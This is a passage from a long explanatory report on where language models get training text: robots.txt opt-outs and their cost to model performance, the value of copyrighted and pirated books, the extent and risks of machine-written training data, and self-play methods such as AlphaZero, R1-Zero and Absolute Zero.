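Site owners who object to AI training usually say so in robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) which pages to leave alone. Crawlers can ignore it. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a stronger protocol, argues that robots.txt signals a preference but is being used as if it were a licensing system.

The best-known measurement of how much training text is restricted comes from the Data Provenance Initiative. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined three large web datasets that developers commonly train on. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of tokens that robots.txt files closed to AI crawlers rose from almost nothing to about 5%, and to more than 25% among the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service, which crawlers cannot easily read, restricted 45% of C4, one of the three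 datasets.

Later surveys count websites instead of tokens. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) summarises research that found new rules spread quickly at first, then more slowly. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that in August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular sites blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. Figures for 2026 differ widely. Andrews's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* reports that nearly four in ten of the world's top sites block AI crawlers that obey robots.txt, while HasData's *The AI Crawler Block Index* found that 15% of 10,894 domains blocked at least one AI crawler. Both surveys come from companies that sell web-scraping tools, and they sampled different sites.

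News organisations have gone furthest in blocking AI training crawlers, and Press Gazette reports that eight in ten of the biggest news websites block them. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, so a developer who obeys every refusal may be left with less news and less reliable news.

Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to PPC Land. PPC Land also reports that 15% of the AI programs that fetch pages in Europe reached pages that sites had put off limits, though these programs mostly look things up for users and do not gather training data. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, can block a crawler at the network instead of relying on it to obey robots.txt.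 It announced that from 15 September 2026 it would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertising, for domains new to its service, according to Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs*. If many sites adopt this kind of block, developers will lose access to new pages whether or not they respect robots.txt.

### What a developer loses by obeying

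In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance a model loses when its developers respect websites' opt-outs from AI crawling. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, and removed every site that had blocked any of about a dozen AI crawlers by January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens. They trained one model on the full set and another on what remained, each with 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training. The difference between the two models' scores is the "data compliance gap".

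On ten general tests, the model that saw everything averaged 42.5 and the compliant one 42.8. When the team also removed 1,158 news publishers, another 4% of the tokens, the average was 42.6. These averages could miss a loss, because some of the tests were too hard for models this small. On CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options, both models scored between 20% and 21%, about what guessing would give. The compliant model's lead comes entirely from Winogrande, a two-option test on which it scored 57.5 against 52.2. Without that test, it trails by 0.3 points. The compliant model still learned from a great deal of copyrighted text, because most of the remaining 92% belongs to people who hadn't objected.

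Copies explain part of the result. Fan and colleagues searched both datasets for documents that shared a run of 50 words with a New York Times page. These made up 0.354% of the full set and 0.267% of the compliant one, so about three quarters of them remained despite the newspaper's refusal, often because blogs had reposted its articles.

Specialist knowledge was harder to replace. The team took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and continued training it on 100 billion more, using either compliant text alone or the same text with pages from refusing sites added back. Adding the medical sites, such as WebMD and the journals of the American Medical Association, raised its score from 61.4 to 63.0 on a test of biomedical research questions and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a test of health and science claims. Adding news and mathematics sites made no consistent difference. The medical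 sites supplied about 10 billion tokens and the news sites about 1 billion, so the difference in results may partly reflect the amount of text added.

Tests on small models show little about how much knowledge is lost when protected text is left out, and the clearest example is a test on New York Times articles. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 four-option questions about facts in the articles. The model trained on all the data answered 28.9% correctly and the compliant model 27.5%, a gap no bigger than sampling error, and neither did much better than guessing. GPT-4o, a large commercial model, answered 89.8% correctly without being shown the articles. The two smaller models had 1.5 billion parameters each, too few to learn these facts even when the articles were in the training data.

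Apertus, a Swiss family of open models with up to 70 billion parameters, follows the same rule at a larger scale. Its developers applied websites' current opt-outs retroactively to pages collected years earlier. This is stricter than the European opt-out, which does not apply to lawful copies made earlier. *Apertus* (2025) reports a larger loss of tokens in English than in other languages. The project shows that a 70-billion-parameter model can be trained under the rule, but measuring how much performance the model lost would require training an otherwise identical one on the unfiltered text.

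### What books and newspapers are worth in Norwegian

In late 2023 Norwegian publishers asked their government for compensation if developers used their works, and the culture ministry told the National Library to find out what those works contribute to language models. With the rights holders' consent, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each and tested them on 28 Norwegian tasks (*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, 2024).

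A model trained on 82 billion words, including the publishers' books and newspapers, had a total score 6.73% higher than one trained for the same number of steps on 40 billion words without them. That figure overstates the effect of the protected works alone, because they account for only about 27 billion of the 42 billion extra words. The rest was more web text, code and text in other languages.

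The team also trained the first model further on one kind of protected text at a time. Newspapers raised its score by 6.37% and nonfiction books by 3.22%, while fiction lowered it by 1.40%. The newspapers mainly improved its Norwegian. Its score for grammar and idiom rose from 38.3 to 58.2 and its translation score from 41.6 to 52.9, but its world knowledge barely changed and its reading comprehension fell. Fiction made its writing more varied, and de la Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that their tests did not measure storytelling or creative writing, where novels would be most likely to help.

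Almost all of the gain disappeared when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, instead of training a model from scratch. Adding the protected works then raised the total by less than 1%. The team offers two explanations, which have opposite implications for payment. A model already trained on a great deal of text may gain little from more text of any kind, in which case the protected works are worth little to a large developer. Or Mistral's undisclosed training data may have included similar works, in which case its developer had already benefited from them.

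After hearing the results, some rights holders demanded a reinterpretation of the agreements that had let the library use their newspapers. The team removed about a billion words and retrained, and the new models performed as well as the old ones. Publishers learned from this that their own newspapers were replaceable, even though the earlier results had shown that newspapers in general were valuable.

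### What pirated books add

Books3 is a collection of about 196,000 pirated books that a programmer put online for training language models. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) used a method from *Speak, Memory* (2023) to test what Books3 added to commercial models. They took up to 100 short passages from each of 12,916 books, hid the name of a character or place in each passage, and asked the model to supply it. People who have not read the book score roughly zero.

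Pirates may prefer popular books, which models also learn about from reviews and summaries, so simply comparing books inside and outside the Books3 collection would be misleading. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used publication year. Books3 draws heavily on books from the early 2010s, and they assume that, once popularity is accounted for, a book's year affects a model's knowledge of it only by affecting whether the book is in Books3.

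By this estimate, inclusion in Books3 raised accuracy by 23% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o, by 7% to 9% for Claude, Gemini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and not at all for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. These are relative gains on low scores, and for the two GPT models they amount to between two and three extra correct answers per hundred. The comparison may understate the effect, because the researchers obtained the full text of every test book from LibGen, another pirate library, so a developer that had used LibGen would have had the comparison books too.

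The gain was larger for less popular books. *Speak, Memory* had already found that GPT-4's accuracy on out-of-copyright books rose with the number of copies on the web. A model can learn about a famous novel from many places, but it may be able to learn the contents of an obscure one only from the book itself. Jia and Nagaraj conclude that writers of unusual works have more bargaining power than the volume of training data suggests.

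In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, Sag objects to calling this "performance". He argues that filling in a hidden name tests whether a model remembers a particular book, and is almost no test of whether it can summarise, translate or reason. He is right that the result doesn't measure general ability. But a company that sells answers about books is selling some of that recall, so losing it matters to its product even if the model reasons just as well.

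There is weaker evidence that books help with more than recall. *Stacked from One* (2026) compared models with and without Books3 in a later stage of pretraining and found that those without it were worse at predicting the text of long documents. The paper suggests that professional authors' writing is more orderly than most web text. Models that predict text better are often more capable, but the comparison did not test capability directly.

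### From small models to frontier models

Larger models might lose more than these experiments suggest, because they can store more specialist detail. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) estimated how much of individual books 14 models had memorised. For Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, the share was 1.19% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 5.46% in the 70-billion version, though for most books it was small in every model. Fan and colleagues also note that their models were too small to test reasoning in mathematics and science, so their experiments would have missed a loss there.

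Other evidence suggests that frontier models would lose less. In the Norwegian experiment, training on a few thousand examples of following instructions cut the advantage of using protected works from 6.7% to 2.9%, and frontier developers do far more post-training. They also have more text from which their models can learn the same facts.

The amount of open text is a more certain obstacle. The cleaned Common Pile has roughly 460 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what Olmo 3 used in pretraining and about an eightieth of what Qwen3 8B used. Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat their better sources six times to reach one trillion tokens, and some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion, a level at which they expected diminishing returns. Open text is growing, and about half of the collection dates from 2020 or later, but a frontier developer limited to it would still run short quickly.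 It would need more text, perhaps made by having models expand what it has, as was done with Wikipedia articles for the SYNTH corpus.

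## How much of a recent model's training text is machine-written?

Most developers of leading models don't publish this figure, but where they do, it can reach about half. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the training of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, which are unrelated to Kimi K2, a Chinese model described below. Four of the six were pretrained on the same 22 trillion tokens, and by the team's count other models wrote about 10 trillion of them. Those 10 trillion tokens are more than twenty times the size of the cleaned Common Pile.

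Most machine-written training text still began with something a person wrote. How much control this leaves the writer depends on how the developer turns the original into training text.

### How a model writes training text

The simplest method is to have a model rewrite an existing document and then train on the new version, often together with the original. *Kimi K2* (2025), the training report for a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes the process. The Kimi team asks a model to restate knowledge-rich texts faithfully in various styles and from various points of view. The model rewrites long texts in short chunks, because models tend to cut long outputs short, and a program joins the results. The team compares the meaning of each rewritten passage with that of its source. It also turns mathematical documents into study notes and translates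 good mathematics from other languages into English.

Instead of rewriting text, developers can show the model the same text several times. The Kimi team compared the two methods on an early version of K2, using Wikipedia text and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model answered 23.76% correctly after ten passes over the original text, 27.39% after ten passes over one rewritten version, and 28.94% after a single pass over ten different rewritings. The facts were the same in all three cases, so the gain came from the variety of wording. The team still rewrote each of its large collections at most twice. It considers scaling this further an open problem because the rewriting model can invent facts.

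Rewriting can also make poor text useful for training. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model with 2.7 billion parameters. Its developers took 84 billion tokens of web text that a filter had scored low for educational value and had a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite it in the style of expert textbooks, children's textbooks or blogs. A model trained only on the rewritten text matched models trained on better original text and clearly beat one trained on poor original text. The rewritten text was shorter, at 73 billion tokens, probably because rewriting removed repetition and chatter. A developer shut out of the best websites could therefore make up some of the loss by rewriting pages it would otherwise discard.

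Another method is to generate questions and answers from a document. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team does this for a programming model. A larger Qwen model reads a web page, writes several progressively harder questions that make sense without the page, and answers them from the page's content. It may skip a page that is too poor. The team also tried turning pages into Wikipedia-style articles, but the model sometimes invented references and web addresses. The team now allows only rewriting that preserves the original content.

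For its best web pages, the K2-Horizon team wrote a program that adds questions about the page itself, such as how often the letter g occurs, and computes the exact answers without using a model.

The third method starts from something much smaller than a document, such as a topic, a mathematics problem or a programming concept. Microsoft's Phi-1.5, a small model from 2023, was trained mostly on textbooks written by another model. More recently, developers have had models write out long chains of reasoning, which are rare on the web because people usually publish their conclusions without their false starts. *K2-Horizon* describes both approaches at scale. For programming, the team combined 1,304 algorithms and data structures with random snippets of real code and random settings for difficulty, subject and style. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote 259 million tasks from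 these combinations and then solved them, writing out its reasoning.

The largest part of K2-Horizon's synthetic text, 3.18 trillion tokens, began with about 6 million questions that a model had derived from existing collections, including questions from Quora. For each question, a search program retrieved eight documents from an index of 994 million web documents. GPT-OSS then used them to write a legal memorandum, a lesson plan, a project plan or a counterfactual argument. These texts are new in form, but their content depends heavily on what people had put on the web.

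Developers disagree about how much machine-written text to check. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a strict procedure for translating English documents into twelve Indian languages. A model scores each translation from 0 to 100 against the original, rewrites any that score below 75, and discards those that fail again. The same model produces the translations, and NVIDIA acknowledges that the model may be biased towards its own work.

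The K2-Horizon team leaves most of its synthetic text unchecked. It argues that a worked solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, so discarding it would waste good examples and reduce variety. This is plausible for mathematics and programming but less convincing for facts, because a wrong date in a biography has no valid steps around it to learn from.

### What training reports disclose

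*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report for a Chinese open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), from a small American company, show how differently developers treat the subject. The table compares them with the reports already described and Microsoft's report on Phi-4, a small model from December 2024.

| Report | Tokens used | Machine-written text |
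|---|---|---|
| *K2-Horizon* | 22 trillion | About 10 trillion, broken down by method |
| Phi-4 | About 10 trillion | 40% synthetic, plus 15% rewritten web pages |
| *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* | Mixes of 10 and 20 trillion | More than 8 trillion generated |
| *Kimi K2* | 15.5 trillion | Methods described, no share |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | More than 32 trillion | No share in its account of the data |
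| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | Trillions, in midtraining | "The minimum amount" needed, no figure |

The amount of text a developer generates can differ greatly from the amount it trains on. Arcee generated 8 trillion tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rewritten web text, which would make up roughly 40% of the larger mix if each were included once. NVIDIA generated 2.83 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages, but the training stage that drew on them included only 10 billion tokens of Indian-language text, some of it natural. NVIDIA is releasing the rest. The supply chain for synthetic data can also still include an outside vendor, as when a separate company, DatologyAI, curated all of Arcee's pretraining data.

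Developers also draw the line between natural and synthetic text in different places. The Qwen team has a model rewrite web pages to remove advertisements and formatting errors, and counts the result as natural data. These edits matter, because in the team's tests they raised scores on one programming benchmark from 54.4 to 63.1 and on another from 36.0 to 48.4.

The K2-Horizon figure is ambiguous in the same way. The 10 trillion tokens include only the team's reasoning, behaviour and instruction data, which made up about 45% of an earlier version of the final data mix. The team counts public web datasets separately, although about three quarters of the tokens it kept from the main ones were rewritings, translations or question-and-answer pairs. Machine-written text therefore probably makes up more than half of these models' training data. A law that required developers to report a synthetic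 share would first need to define "synthetic".

NVIDIA discloses much about how it makes synthetic text. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it extended its rewriting of web pages from the highest quality tier to the next one, which yielded 2.1 trillion new tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes synthetic legal datasets that raised a smaller model's average score on a legal reasoning test from 64.6 to 74.7. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) provides the clearest form of disclosure, a full list of its datasets with the share of each, from which readers can calculate totals. NVIDIA's specialised and instruction datasets, which are largely synthetic, make up 12.7%.

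The most capable open-weight models are harder to assess. *Kimi K3* (2026), the report on K2's 2.8-trillion-parameter successor, partly attributes a roughly 2.5-fold gain in efficiency to "refined training and data recipes" in its abstract. Kimi (2026) used the same phrase when it launched the model. Neither source describes the data, and there are allegations about where some of it came from.

Closed laboratories disclose even less. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, lists internally generated data among the model's sources, along with public web pages, third-party data and data from consenting users. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, mentions public information, information from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provided or generated. Neither card gives an amount for any source, so outsiders cannot tell whether a closed frontier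 model's training text was a tenth synthetic or mostly synthetic.

### SYNTH: 80 million tokens turned into 80 billion

The openly documented SYNTH corpus tests how far a developer can go with very little human text. *It's All Training* (2026), by the French company PleIAs and several universities, describes how the team expanded 58,698 Wikipedia articles, totaling about 80 million tokens, into almost 80 billion tokens. Most of the articles come from a list of those that Wikipedia's volunteers consider vital, and the team added others on law, medicine and chemistry.

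The team used two helper models to write the text. The query model takes a segment of an article and writes a question about it, following random instructions about the type of question, its difficulty, the imagined user, the language and the style. The team made about a hundred passes over each segment. One question in five is unanswerable, ambiguous or based on a mistake, so that the finished model learns to refuse, correct or hedge. The reasoning model then receives the question, the segment and the most similar paragraph from elsewhere in the collection, and writes a chain of reasoning and an answer. Other parts of SYNTH cover arithmetic, editing, creative writing and answering questions from supplied documents.

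The helpers themselves came from much larger training runs. The team built the query model on Google's open-weight Gemma 3, because prompting a large model with varied instructions produced questions that were too similar. It trained both helpers on examples written by a frontier model. SYNTH therefore needs only a small amount of human text directly, but it inherits whatever its generators learned from their own training text.

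To isolate the effect of the data, the team trained three identical 600-million-parameter models with the same computing budget, one on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia, and one on educational PDF documents from the web. The models trained on natural text couldn't produce valid multiple-choice answers, so the team gave them brief post-training before testing them. Even so, the SYNTH model led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones.

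That lead overstates the advantage of synthetic text. Neither comparison model was trained on the broad web mixture that a developer would normally choose, and the Wikipedia model was trained on the same 9 billion tokens about seventeen times, a poor use of training according to the Kimi experiment. SYNTH also consists largely of questions and answers, so the model trained on it saw something close to the test format throughout training. The team argues that format cannot explain the gap because it remained after post-training. However, both comparison models still scored about 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing, so the brief post-training may not have taught them to use what they had learned.

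Comparing the SYNTH model with a good commercial model avoids this problem. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B is about the same size but was trained on roughly 36 trillion tokens, compared with 158 billion for the SYNTH model. The SYNTH model trailed it by 4.7 points on 22 multiple-choice tests and by only 0.7 points on eight open-ended ones. These token counts leave out the text used to train Gemma and the frontier model, so they measure only what the last developer had to collect. That is still the relevant measure for a developer trying to do without other people's text.

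The model did much worse on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, such as ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The team asked a larger SYNTH model, with 13 billion parameters of which about 1 billion are active at a time, to describe people, places and things. On subjects from the seed articles, it declined to answer 20% of the time, and 82% of its checkable claims were right. On 600 subjects from good Wikipedia articles outside the seed set, it declined 67% of the time, and 62% of its claims were right. On those same 600 subjects, OLMoE, a web-trained model with the same number of active parameters, declined 7% of the time, and 81% of its claims were right. Expanding the 58,698 seed articles a thousandfold taught the SYNTH model their contents thoroughly but little else.

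### Does training on machine-written text make models worse?

If models keep learning from text that models wrote, mistakes and omissions may build up from one generation to the next, a process called model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who introduced the term, published the best-known demonstration in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on it, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

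Rare content disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a million, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million documents. The chance that none of them contains the fact is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. In that case, the next model never encounters the fact, and later models can't recover it from their predecessors' text. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) notes that edited versions of real text hold up better than text that models generate from scratch.

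In Shumailov's experiment each generation threw away all earlier data, which no sensible developer would do. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if developers keep the human text and add synthetic text to it. They could work out the answer exactly for linear regression, which fits a simple weighted formula to noisy data. Let E be the expected error from fitting one batch. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, it adds a fresh error of the same size, so the error after n generations is nE and grows without limit. If each generation trains on everything so far, the newest batch is only 1/n of the data. Its noise shifts the result by 1/n as much and adds only E/n² to the expected error. The total is then

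E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds E × π²/6, or about 1.64E. Their experiments with small language models showed the same pattern.

Developers want a model's error to keep shrinking, not just to stop growing. In a related mathematical setting, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) showed that even 1% of synthetic data can keep the error from shrinking further as the dataset grows. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues, from the same group, found that training on selected outputs can avoid collapse if something can pick out the good outputs more reliably than the generator produces them. Tests for computer programs and checkers for proofs do this well, but there is no equally easy check for an essay on medieval trade.

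In practice, developers mostly worry about text that is too repetitive, which can happen in a single generation. When GPT-OSS wrote programming tasks for the K2-Horizon team, 73% of them ended with "Good luck!", and the team had to remove the phrase. More than 80% of the team's mathematics problems came from templates. Questions about whether a number is prime, or what its prime factors are, made up only 4% of the problems but accounted for 70% of the GPT-OSS solutions that exceeded the length limit. The team measured repetition by compressing the text, since repetitive files shrink more. Text from an early version of its pipeline shrank noticeably more than natural text, while text from the final version, which used web search and more varied prompts, came close to natural text. Compression detects repeated wording better than repeated ideas, so this test could miss repetition in a corpus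 that makes the same few points in many ways.

Developers could also cause collapse unintentionally by training on web data, which now contains a great deal of machine-written text. DeepSeek filters mass-produced and templated pages out of its web data to reduce the risk. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* reports that heavy use of synthetic data improves performance on the targeted tasks but can make a model less varied and less adaptable. The evidence gives developers a reason to keep their existing human text and continue collecting more, but it doesn't support the hope that AI companies will ruin their models by training on synthetic text and then have to return to human authors on the authors' terms.

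### Seeds and generators

Synthetic text can largely solve the problem of volume. Rewriting the cleaned Common Pile twice, the most the Kimi team did with its collections, would give a developer about 1.4 trillion tokens, including the originals. Expanding the Common Pile by the same factor as PleIAs expanded Wikipedia would give 460 trillion, more than Caputo's estimate of all the text in the world. Rights holders therefore have little bargaining power if they rely on developers running out of text.

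Expansion adds few facts, however, so the range of the seed text limits what the model can know. This limit seems to matter more for large models. The K2-Horizon team compared a data mix rich in web text with one rich in instruction-style data. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, the instruction-heavy mix scored higher, averaging 40.5 to 36.6 over 13 tests. The team then used many small training runs to predict scores for a model with 31 billion parameters, and the web-heavy mix came out ahead, 57.4 to 55.1. That model is about twenty times the size of the largest one in the small runs, and some of the "web" text was itself rewritten. But the prediction fits the weakness of the SYNTH models, and the team found it convincing enough to rely on for its main training runs.

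Small, specialised seeds can also be valuable. PleIAs expanded about 93 million tokens on telecommunications, nearly all from the technical standards for mobile networks, into 460 million. Further training on this text raised its 600-million-parameter model from 41.6% to 56.7% on a telecommunications test. On another set of questions, graded by a Claude model, a version trained only on Wikipedia's telecommunications articles scored 58.7 out of 100, while the version with the standards scored 67.8. These standards are easy to obtain, but the owner of a comparable unpublished collection could withhold far more value than its size suggests, because a developer can now get much more training text from each page.

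Developers also need a model to generate the text. A small model is enough for plain rewriting, and *It's All Training* cites earlier work that found little benefit from using rewriting models larger than about 3 billion parameters. Reasoning and expert material require a more capable model. The South Korean developers of A.X K2 used stronger open models alongside their own to generate new data, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). PleIAs used a frontier model to train its helper models.

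A model's owner can attach conditions to the use of its output. *EngGPT2* (2026) used an NVIDIA dataset partly generated by Qwen and DeepSeek models. Under the dataset's terms, anyone who distributes a model trained on it must also follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. The K2-Horizon team removed the outputs of one Qwen model and of Meta's Llama models from the public datasets it used, presumably to avoid such terms. It could do without them because it could generate text with other open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-120B, which has a permissive licence.

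## Can a model improve by self-play, without human examples?

In self-play, a model produces its own opponents or problems and learns from the results. This works well where a program can score those results, as board games had shown by 2017. Synthetic text always starts from something a person wrote, or from a model that learned from human writing. If a method needed neither, authors and publishers could not limit it by withholding their work.

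### Board games

AlphaZero is a program from Google's DeepMind that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from their rules alone. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues started it with random parameters and had it play against itself. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations, guided by its own neural network. The rules determined the result of each game, scored as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusted the network to predict those results better and to favour the moves the search had ranked highest. The adjusted network then played the next games.

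After four hours of training, AlphaZero played better than Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the other 72. It found the twelve most popular human openings by itself. Some 5,000 specialised chips generated its training games, so computing power replaced records of human play.

Board games suit self-play unusually well. The rules define every possible position, so a simulated game leaves nothing out, and a program can use them to score each game instantly and without error. Conversations and contracts have no such rules, so researchers who use self-play with language models usually start from a pretrained model and look for tasks with a reliable automatic score.

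### Answers that a program can check

Training a reasoning model without worked solutions turned out to be fairly easy. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning without any examples of human reasoning. This wasn't full self-play, because the model did not write the questions. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question in mathematics, programming or logic. A program checked the format of each attempt, and either compared the final answer with the correct one or ran the code against tests.

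The training algorithm compares attempts at the same question with each other. An attempt with reward r has the advantage

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of all the attempts at that question. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, two are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question.

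R1-Zero made more than five million attempts in training. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its own working.

R1's starting model, however, had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Some of that text contained answers from OpenAI's models, which matters in the dispute over whether R1 drew on American systems. DeepSeek credits the large amount of mathematics and code in the training data for the model's ability to produce plausible attempts at all.

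R1-Zero also wrote poorly and mixed languages. To make the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of example conversations, human annotation for tasks without a reliable score, and models that graded helpfulness and safety. The first round of examples lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Further training raised it to 79.8%, barely above R1-Zero. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to general requests, rose from 24.7 to 87.6. Human guidance seems to have helped a great deal on tasks where a program could not check the answer, but little on the rest.

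### A model that writes its own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed the human questions too. One model writes programming problems and then solves them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs the programs and supplies the correct answers. The method discards programs that crash, use risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.

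The reward for proposing a valid problem depends on s, the share of the model's own attempts at it that succeed:

- reward = 1 − s, if some attempts succeed and some fail
- reward = 0, if all succeed or all fail.

If two of eight attempts succeed, s is 0.25 and the reward is 0.75. If none succeed, s is 0 and the second rule sets the reward to 0. Without that rule, an impossible problem would get the maximum reward of 1, and the model would learn to write impossible problems.

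Zhao and colleagues explain that problems of moderate difficulty earn the most. This holds on average, even though one success in eight earns 0.875 and four earn only 0.5, because the model often fails all eight attempts at a very hard problem, which then earns nothing. A problem that it solves once in twenty tries, for example, earns nothing about two times in three. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the expected reward is 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 0.26. The model therefore does best, on average, by writing problems that it solves about a quarter of the time.

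The method raised Qwen2.5-Coder, a coding model with 7 billion parameters, from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics tests. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems, scored 48.6. Three of the four models trained on curated mathematics problems scored higher in mathematics, so the method's lead came from doing well in both subjects. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

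Most of the benefit came from training the model to solve problems rather than to write better ones. The non-coding version of the 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.8 before self-play, 46.8 after the full method, and 45.4 when trained only to solve problems. The team supplied one example program, which returned its input, and considers even that unnecessary. The method still depends on the Python interpreter and on a model already trained on a great deal of human text and code.

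### Real code and invented environments

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that a model trained this way cannot gain knowledge beyond its environment's rules and what it already knows. They compare it to a person who can interact only with a Python interpreter. That person could master the language but would never learn what large, real programs contain.

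Self-play SWE-RL uses real code repositories. The model explores a repository, finds out how to run its tests, and breaks the software by deleting code or undoing an old change. It also weakens the tests so that they miss the fault. The same model then tries to repair the software, with the missing tests as its only description of what is wrong. An attempted repair gets a reward of +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

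Self-play raised the scores of a 32-billion-parameter coding model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It also beat ordinary reinforcement learning that used the same repositories along with fault descriptions and tests that people had written or curated.

This method removes the human-written task but still relies on human work. The test files have to come from the original repository, so the project's programmers wrote most of the grader. When Wei and colleagues simply asked the model for bugs, it made trivial one-line changes. The best results came from a mix of deleting code and undoing past changes to the project. Rewarding bugs of suitable difficulty, an approach adapted from *Absolute Zero*, gave almost the same results as only checking that each bug was valid.

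Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) later found much smaller gains in *SWE-growth*, which reimplemented Self-play SWE-RL for Qwen3-Coder-30B, a finished coding model, using 101 resolved issues as seeds. The model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 29.1%, hardly more than the variation between test runs. Wei and colleagues' model probably gained more because it had more left to learn from practice.

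Liang and colleagues found one reason for the small gain when they examined four attempts at each of 63 generated tasks. All four attempts failed on 47 tasks and all succeeded on 3, so the training algorithm could not compare successes with failures on 79% of the tasks. A stronger model solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once. When the team used the stronger model's solutions as examples and to choose practice tasks, the score reached 31.7%. Training on the stronger model's solutions to ready-made tasks, with no self-play, reached 30.8%, so much of the improvement could have come from distillation.

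*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the most ambitious versions of self-play, in which a model writes whole environments. Each is a program that sets up a situation, responds to the model's actions and scores the outcome. It might be a puzzle game or a set of simulated office tools connected to a database. For each environment, the model also writes a hint that helps without giving away the answer.

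Part of the reward for designing an environment is the model's average score with a hint minus its average score without it. In one environment the model averaged 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without it, a gap of 0.35. A gap near zero usually means the task is too easy, or too hard even with the hint. The rest of the reward favours environments in which the model succeeds 40% to 60% of the time.

SPADE raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning from 50.2 to 58.3. The same model reached 53.0 after training in an existing set of hand-built environments. Most of SPADE's gain came on reasoning puzzles, the tests closest to the games the model had trained on, and scores on two mathematics competitions rose by only about a point each.

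In SPADE too, human text supplied the variety. SPADE gave the model fresh samples from a pool of 15,000 mathematics and science documents as it designed its games. The games scored 0.68 for diversity with the documents and 0.04 without them, where 1 means every game is different. A version with the documents but no training in design scored 0.70. But 15,000 documents are very few, and they came from large existing collections, so none of their authors gains bargaining power from SPADE.

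| Method | Starting model | Source of the tasks | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Random parameters | Games against itself | The rules, including the scoring |
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base, after 14.8 trillion tokens | Existing questions | Questions, answers and tests |
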